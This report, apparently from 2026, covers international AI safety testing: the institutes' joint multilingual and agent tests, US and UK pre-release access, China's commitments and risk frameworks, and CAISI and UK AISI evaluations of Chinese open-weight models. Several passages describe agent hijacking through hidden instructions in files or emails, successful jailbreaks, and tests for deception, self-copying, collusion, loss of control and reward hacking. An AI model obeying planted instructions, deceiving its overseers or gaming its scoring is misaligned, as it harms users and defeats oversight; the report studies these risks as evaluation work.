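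It is harder to tell how far different institutes would have agreed with each other. Singapore repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and found the results consistent enough to use a single run. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves to see whether a different computing setup would change the results. But usually only one institute judged the answers in a given language, so differences between languages might partly reflect who judged them. National law can also change the right answer. Canada's institute wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian testers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

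In the latest exercise the institutes tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and another on cybersecurity, led by Britain. Singapore's strand had 158 tasks, which institutes translated from English into eight languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. Still others were harmless but vague, such as emailing someone whose name matched several contacts. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not send real money or data. An agent failed if it carried out a harmful task or refused a harmless one.

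According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, the main aim of the joint testing was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. Judges in Singapore's strand received the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions, because testers who look only at the final answer can miss what the agent did to reach it.

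The pilot and the language exercise included no Chinese models. Seah and colleagues do not name the two agents tested in Singapore's strand. One was a smaller open-weight model whose developer claimed support for English, French and Hindi but not Mandarin, so it was almost certainly not Chinese. The other was a larger closed model that could have come from anywhere. The institutes could easily have included a Chinese open-weight model in any of the exercises, since they wouldn't have needed permission, and they have since tested such models on their own. They also had native Mandarin speakers, whom they used to judge French and American models.

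The United States is also missing from the participant lists for both the language and agent exercises, although it remained a member of the Network. The reports contain no explanation. The government with the best access to frontier models therefore stayed out of most of the Network's joint testing.

The remaining members also had unequal roles. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya moved from judging answers to designing tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. There is no record that Kenya ran a model itself. Kenyan researchers had a real part in the Network's work, but they depended on computers and model access that others controlled.

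### Access to unreleased models

All the models named so far were available for anyone to download. The American and British institutes came closest to the joint testing described in the Bletchley statement through a separate arrangement, after their governments signed a memorandum on AI testing in April 2024. Later that year, the institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. They examined whether the models could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development. They also tried to get past Claude's safeguards, and the Americans succeeded in most of their attempts. The institutes published their reports in November and December 2024, shortly after the companies released the models.

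A foreign government's institute had thus tested American models before release, jointly with the US government. No law in either country required the companies to give access. They presumably did so because they had safety concerns, wanted good relations with both governments, and had customers and staff in Britain. Only the safety concerns would have given them a reason to invite a Chinese institute.

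Voluntary access has drawbacks even among allies. Around the time of the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* quoted critics who had interviewed many evaluators. The critics said evaluation practices suited companies better than the public or regulators, because large companies prioritised performance and risks to their reputation.

Access in the United States has since widened. With the agreements of May 2026, every major American frontier developer now takes part in CAISI's testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements have also become more national in purpose. NIST says they help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", and its announcement does not mention sharing results with foreign institutes. The British government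 signed legally non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 that include cooperation with UK AISI.

By mid-2026, American companies' participation had become harder to call purely voluntary. Two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that for the time being the government was "approving access customer by customer". Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* called this a de facto licensing regime. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor what the tests would measure (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for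 testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still not public.

This pressure gives the US government more control over its own developers, but it doesn't give other governments the same control. If the White House delays a release until American testers are satisfied, British or Japanese testers gain extra time only if the company or Washington chooses to involve them. Washington treated its decisions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as a national matter, though people in many countries were using the models or waiting to use them.

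CAISI has also had an unsettled year, which makes it a less predictable partner for other institutes. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI's first new director of 2026, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and Arvind Raman replaced him as acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* notes. That month the administration was reportedly planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that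 the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Foreign governments may be slower to rely on American test results if they suspect political influence, and Beijing would have more reason than most to suspect it.

### How international the arrangement is

Ten members have agreed on common methods, tested models together and published guidance. As far as methods go, the term "international testing regime" fits this work fairly well. Institutes on five continents know more than they did in 2023 about how to test a model in Korean or Kiswahili, and about when not to trust an AI judge. If two institutes report different results for the same model, they are now more likely to find out why.

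The network is poorly suited to securing access to models, because no member has a right to examine a model developed in another member's territory before its release, and no member has a duty to order its own developers to allow it. The 2024 tests of Claude and o1 show that foreign testers can gain access, but an American company could refuse UK AISI without breaking any agreement between governments. In at least the first two joint exercises, the institutes avoided this problem by choosing models they could test without anyone's permission.

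For the same reason, China loses less than one might expect by being excluded from the Network. The Network has published its reports and best-practice guidance, and Singapore put the language exercise's datasets and its testing software online. A laboratory in Beijing can download all of this, along with Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and repeat much of the work. It has no part in the members' discussions and no say in how they design the tests. It would also miss whatever members share privately, which could matter for the most dangerous subjects. In a post described by UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material, such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons.

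Membership in the Network would not have given China access to unreleased American models, because it does not give Japan or Kenya that access. A Chinese institute would still have had to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for it, and neither company accepts even ordinary customers in China.

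## From late 2024: China's own safety commitments and tests

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments of their own. Since then, Chinese institutions have set up a counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad, written thresholds for severe risks, and tested Chinese and Western models against them. Much of this resembles the work of American and British organisations, but foreign governments still learn little from it about what unreleased Chinese models can do.

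### The commitments of December 2024

The first signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) included many of the country's best-known developers, such as Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance's Volcano Engine. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was not on the first list. Each company promised to put someone in charge of AI safety, test its models before release, protect its data and infrastructure, tell the public about its models' limits and risks, and study the safety of newer applications such as AI agents.

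Singer (2025) compared this text with the Seoul commitments in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He found so many similar promises, some in identical words, that he thought Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese text. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached several Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there. Singer argues that governance ideas last longer in China if officials can trace them to Chinese roots, so a domestic version may have been easier for the other companies to sign.

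The two texts differ more on the points that would matter to a foreign government:

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | The company's staff and outsiders look for severe risks | Experts test models before release or update. For large models, the priorities are reasoning, decision-making and reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
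| Risk thresholds | The company sets limits for intolerable risk and does not develop or deploy a model that it cannot keep below them | The company defines "realistic" risk baselines, with no promise to stop if a model exceeds them |
| Disclosure | The company publishes a safety framework and shares sensitive details with trusted actors, including its home government | The company explains its safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks |
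| Outside testing | The company considers it "as appropriate" | No specific promise |

The most important difference is on thresholds. If a company that signed in Seoul found that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and could not fix the problem, it would have to withhold the model to keep its word. A company that signed only the Chinese text could describe the danger, take some measure against it and release the model anyway. Singer suggests that Beijing may have considered red lines too restrictive when it wanted AI to boost the economy. The Chinese text is stronger on the security of data and infrastructure, and it provides for "appropriate safety measures" when companies publish their models openly.

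The Chinese text doesn't list biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks as subjects for testing, so a company could meet the red-teaming promise by thoroughly testing how its model answers medical and legal questions.

Chinese companies may still take these promises more seriously than the wording requires. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance, and a think tank under the ministry announced the commitments. According to Singer, recommendations and a pledge from the alliance in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies therefore have reason to treat a voluntary text as a sign of possible regulation. In July 2025, seven months after signing, DeepSeek and other signatories disclosed how they had carried out the commitments.

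### A safety institute without its own testers

China also needed an organisation that could talk to the new AI safety institutes abroad. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its debut at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's equivalent of those institutes.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drew on dozens of interviews and found that the association was a coalition of existing institutions. Tsinghua University seems to be at its centre, since the association's listed phone number and address are both there. The other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two bodies under the industry ministry. One of these is the China Academy of Information and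 Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank that announced the 2024 commitments.

In June 2025 CnAISDA did not appear to have staff, researchers or a budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad, and Singer and colleagues saw few signs that it would take on domestic work. They suggest that a coalition suited the government because it required neither choosing one institution over the others nor imposing binding safety requirements on developers.

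Some of the members do test models. Singer and colleagues describe tests for content that the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image, and tests of whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. They say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

If British officials wanted to propose a joint test, they could contact CnAISDA. It would then have to find testers at one of its members and persuade a company to provide the model, because it has no known power to demand one. UK AISI also needs consent, but it has its own testers. American officials would also face a problem because the US government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. Singapore has nevertheless worked with the academy on red-teaming.

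CnAISDA's stated aims cover severe risks. A document from its launch calls for early warning thresholds for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The association has added more to China's diplomacy than to its testing, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* raises the possibility that it is "mostly talk". That would be unfair to its members, some of whom had been testing models before the association existed.

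### Red lines, yellow lines and test results

The most detailed Chinese thresholds come from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. They published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and a second version a year later. A "red line" in the framework is an outcome the developer must not allow, and a "yellow line" is an early warning that the developer needs stronger safeguards. The second version has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control.

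The results put a model in one of three zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone with standard precautions. A model in the yellow zone needs more safeguards and specific authorisation, and one in the red zone needs restrictions on its development or deployment. Testers consider what the model can do, where people will use it and who might misuse it. A model that is good at finding flaws in software might therefore be acceptable through a monitored service, but not as a free download.

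*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this scheme to Chinese and Western models in seven areas. Three were cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion. The other four were things a model might do on its own: conducting AI research without control, deceiving its overseers, copying itself, and colluding with other models. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests.

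No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for deception and self-copying, although some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the testers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and said they needed a more detailed study of how an attacker might proceed. The models in this round are now old, so the results are more useful for understanding Chinese testing methods than for judging the risks of current models.

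A second round of tests, reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covered five areas. It added 17 harder scenarios for autonomous cyberattacks and a method in which attacking and defending teams work to repair software flaws automatically.

Concordia AI also runs a public monitor of risks from the leading models. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the monitor began with 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four areas of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia AI built it partly because developers' assessments of their own models lack common standards and independent checks. Because it covers both American and Chinese developers, it is closer to a common measure than anything the companies publish themselves.

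Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that the monitor had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August the newsletter reported that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. A monitor like this can show which released models look riskier, but it can't replace testing before release.

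Other Chinese institutions use different tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a city-level institute. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most had insufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Chinese testers are evidently willing to publish unflattering results. But China has no single official test for severe risks that every developer must pass, so a developer that reports good results may have chosen the test that suited it.

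### The state's framework

The government has also published guidance on severe risks, most of it not legally binding. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 under the direction of the internet regulator, the CAC. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version a "toolbox" of risks, principles and countermeasures rather than a new law.

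The committee has since updated the framework every September. The 2025 version classified risks more finely and introduced principles for grading them (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in it about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. They noted its call for an "AI safety assessment system". They thought good evaluations would be critical if China wanted to make frontier models safer without heavy regulation, but that the science of measuring these risks was still immature everywhere.

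Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, shortly after China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and the use of AI in biology. The committee also wants open-source communities and developers of open models to agree on common rules, warn users about risks and say which uses are prohibited.

Other documents from the past two years are less relevant to severe risks. In September 2025 TC260 published guidelines for grading and responding to AI security incidents, but they do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a passage on AI but placed no new binding duties on developers. In 2026 the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an AI agent, made agent safety a national concern, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that China was already drafting security standards for agents.

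Beijing may not have decided how seriously to take the most extreme risks. The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models accepted that people could lose control of very advanced AI, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. An expert in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said the government had put AI safety up for discussion but had not "made up their mind on what they think of it". The regulator's warning and the new framework came later and suggest that official concern has grown, but neither legally requires developers to test for these risks.

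### What developers disclose

By one simple count, American developers have published more than Chinese developers about how they manage severe risks. Most of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks in 2025 were American, and none was Chinese. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which also gives the total as twelve, describes a framework as a policy that explains how a company manages risks and why this keeps them at an acceptable level.

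This count leaves out the Shanghai framework, which did not come from a commercial developer. It is also an imperfect measure, because a company with an impressive framework may publish little about a particular model. A better measure would record, for each major release of 2026, whether the developer published the methods and results of its tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks. No such independent count appears to be available for Chinese developers, so any precise percentage for either country would be misleading.

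Individual cases suggest that Chinese developers are paying more attention to severe risks. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported that Moonshot AI had curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks and that ByteDance had a new safety department. It also reported that DeepSeek had found ways to reduce reward hacking, in which an AI agent games the measure used to score it. According to CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie have spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

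Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has given the most detailed account of how it releases a model. It released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026 because the model's abilities could be used for harm as well as good. The company first let vetted security partners examine the model. It then widened access and opened its API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses this release as an example. Staff of Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote the document together in November to adapt the Shanghai framework to models that anyone can download. They argue that the developer of a closed model can count its filters and monitoring as protection, because it controls the service. With open weights, they say, the developer should judge the model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out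 of it after further training. An ability that is acceptable in a closed model may therefore be too dangerous in an open one.

Tse and colleagues doubt, with good reason, that built-in safeguards will last. They cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They recommend that developers simulate such attacks before release and give auditors full access to the weights. They also recommend that developers restrict access or release in stages if a model is in the yellow zone, and suspend the release if it crosses a red line. They do not cover loss of control, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely.

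They also want testing to depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. An open model that surpasses them should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light checks. This saves effort on harmless models, but it may be too lenient if the leading closed models are dangerous. If an American company refuses to serve a suspected hacker, he could still download a slightly less capable open Chinese model and use it without any monitoring.

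This document falls just short of the safety framework that Zhipu promised in Seoul. It makes recommendations to developers in general and takes its red lines from the Shanghai framework, but it contains no commitment by Z.AI to withhold a model that crosses them. Tse and colleagues also do not name the partners who examined GLM-5.3 or report what those partners found. A foreign government can learn from the document that Z.AI had a sensible process, but not how dangerous the model was.

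### Whether the evidence is comparable

Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each announce that its new model stayed below its threshold for cyberattacks. The American company may have tested whether its model, with safeguards off, could break into a corporate network on its own. The Chinese company may have tested whether the public version of its model refused to write malicious software. Both announcements could be true even if the Chinese model were much more capable of an attack. The tests could also be the other way round.

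A Japanese official comparing these claims would need to know the tasks, the thresholds, the tools the model could use and the state of its safeguards. Ideally, the official would also have results from a tester independent of the developer. Similar promises provide none of this information. The Seoul commitments don't fully solve the problem, because each company that signed them sets its own thresholds.

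Testers' access to unreleased models widens the difference. American and British testers have examined unreleased American models, but it is unclear whether any Chinese body regularly tests unreleased Chinese models for severe risks. If one does, the US government would probably find the results as hard to obtain as the Chinese government finds CAISI's classified results.

Many Chinese experts would object to a comparison that starts from voluntary promises. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports their view that China already has a fairly comprehensive system of AI rules, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. Some therefore ask why Washington keeps presenting itself as the leader on AI safety.

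They have a point about legal force, since China's security assessment is compulsory for AI services offered to the public, while the US government's tests are still mostly voluntary. The objection is less convincing about Western rules as a whole. Some American states have laws on frontier AI, and Tse and colleagues note that European rules require even developers of open models to evaluate them and report serious incidents if the models pose systemic risks.

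China's binding rules also deal mainly with dangers other than severe AI risks. According to Singer and colleagues, the assessments under the 2023 rules on generative AI focus primarily on preventing politically sensitive content, while the documents that address severe risks are mostly voluntary.

Beijing could close much of this gap faster than Washington. It already has a compulsory assessment for public services and several institutes that know how to test for severe risks. If the regulator added those tests to the assessment, China would have a legal requirement that the United States lacks, though perhaps only for public services. Foreign governments would still need Beijing to share the results.

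## 2025 and 2026: Chinese models used and tested abroad

Foreign governments can study a Chinese model without the Chinese government's help if its weights are public. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and businesses in several countries now build on Chinese open-weight models. The American and British testing bodies have examined several of these models, nearly always after release. The EU has passed a law that covers any company offering a model to Europeans, while other governments have mostly restricted Chinese apps.

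### Use outside China

DeepSeek's R1 cost less to use than similar American models and shook stock markets around the world, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 briefly ranked third in the world on an index of model intelligence, but newer American models had pushed it to ninth by September.

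Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had only 10% as many downloads a month after release as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point.

Products built on Chinese models are better evidence of their use than download counts, because a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, then Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen.

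The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Their joint report of 20 November concluded that companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and competitive with leading American systems. The committees found much of this use hard to track, since a company can rename a model and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment and want Congress to act, so they had little reason to play down the spread.

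Price seems to be the main attraction. In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, a manager at the security company Forescout said that Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less to run. Buyers also value the control these models give them. Hugging Face, the American model-sharing platform, used a Chinese open-weight model while dealing with an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Closed models can be awkward for this work because the filters that stop attackers may also stop defenders investigating an attack.

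These developers no longer fit the home-market category, but most of their foreign users pay them nothing, so foreign governments have little leverage over the developers. That may be changing, as the House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, which would prevent foreign testers from downloading them.

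### Downloaded weights and services in China

Someone who uses DeepSeek's app sends prompts to the company's servers in China. The company can store them, change the model or close the account, and Chinese authorities can demand the data. A business that runs the downloaded weights on its own servers sends nothing back to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek cannot alter or withdraw the copy. The model may still give biased answers or follow a hacker's instructions, because those faults can be in the weights.

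CAISI's tests mostly concern the second kind of use. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's API. CAISI warns that tests through the API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A ministry deciding whether its staff may use a Chinese chatbot would therefore learn only part of what it needs from these reports.

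### What CAISI found

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. CAISI has done so at least six times, once jointly with UK AISI.

| Chinese model | Release | Results published | Capability compared with leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Behind the best one on almost every benchmark |
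| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Behind on cyber and software tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About 8 months behind overall |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Level with a model 6 months older overall, and 4 months older on cyber |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 16 July 2026, weights due by 27 July | 23 July 2026 | Well behind on cyber |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | About 4 months behind on cyber |

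To estimate a gap in months, CAISI assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. It models the chance of success as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ converts the difference into a probability that is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI fits these values to all the results and puts the models on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times higher. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

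The results behind this average varied widely by subject. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems. On rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On hacking puzzles the scores were 32% and 71%, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the puzzles.

DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report suggest a gap of about two months. CAISI found a larger gap partly because it included private tests, which a developer cannot easily train for.

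CAISI's 2025 report was especially critical of DeepSeek's security. It tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents using American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords in a simulation. NIST reported that R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models.

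By mid-2026 at least one Chinese developer had improved. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, though an automated search for attacks tailored to each model succeeded sooner on GLM-5.2 than on closed American models. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks on software flaws without stating a malicious purpose.

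In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is weak evidence about whether GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

CAISI also measures how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party positions. In 2025, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models did. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the censorship.

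### Whether the comparisons are fair

Commerce Secretary Lutnick welcomed the first report as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI tests models for Chinese Communist Party narratives, but its reports describe no similar test for American government narratives. A foreign official could reasonably suspect that an agency ordered to study "adversary" AI would choose tests that favour its own side.

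The 2025 claim about cost gives some support to this suspicion. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American models, but it based this on one American model that was 35% cheaper on average for similar performance. The joint study of Kimi K3 has a different weakness, which is that outsiders cannot repeat its comparison without knowing which American models it used. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the study compared Kimi K3's score of 32.2% with an average of 76.2% for unnamed American models.

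CAISI also turned off the American models' outer safeguards when it measured ability and left them on when it measured safety. This is sensible, but it means the safety tests compared a complete American service with a downloaded Chinese model without a company's filters around it. Z.ai's own service might have refused more requests.

CAISI's later reports answer some of these objections. For V4 Pro, CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check its setup. It also explained that it compared costs with GPT-5.4 mini because every other American model was either much weaker on public benchmarks or much more expensive per token. This time it found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI probably would not have published that finding, or the good results on hijacking, if it only wanted to make Chinese models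 look bad. The political framing is a reason to check CAISI's headlines against its data, but the measurements look broadly sound.

### Britain's measurements

UK AISI provides a useful check because it does not have CAISI's instructions about adversaries. In July 2026 it tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the two models performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

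The first part consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that require a decade of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. CAISI also found these two models comparable. V4-Pro did about as well as a model five months older.

In the second part, the models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this exercise, so the headline range understates its lag. UK AISI gives these results less weight because it used few simulated networks. It also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled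 lacked hacking skill or the ability to plan.

One full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, both Chinese models. A criminal could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which might partly make up for V4-Pro's lower skill.

UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions from these results about abilities other than hacking. CAISI's estimates support this warning, since CAISI found both models further behind overall than UK AISI found them on short hacking tasks. UK AISI also could not predict whether open models would match the leap that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made in April 2026.

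GLM-5.3 seems to have come close to Mythos by August. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result fits CAISI's estimate of a four-month gap. CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test on 30 October, which found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

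Other tests gave quite different results. GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 simulated attacks in a test by the security company Irregular, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar test. In November an Israeli company, A Security, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding planted flaws in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. A Security ran the models with its own software and tested none from Anthropic. Finding a flaw in a web application is also easier than taking over a whole network, so a Chinese model can lead at the first task while trailing far behind at the second.

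### What foreign testers still miss

CAISI now publishes its results much sooner. It took eight months after R1's release but only one after GLM-5.2's. The weights are usually still public by then. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August. CAISI's assessment appeared about three weeks after that delay ended, too late to affect the release.

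Kimi K3 was a partial exception because outside testers published results before its weights were due for release. Moonshot opened the service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. British and American testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot then had four days to reconsider the release, though it had no obligation to do so. It would not have had that chance if it had released the weights at once, because released weights cannot be recalled.

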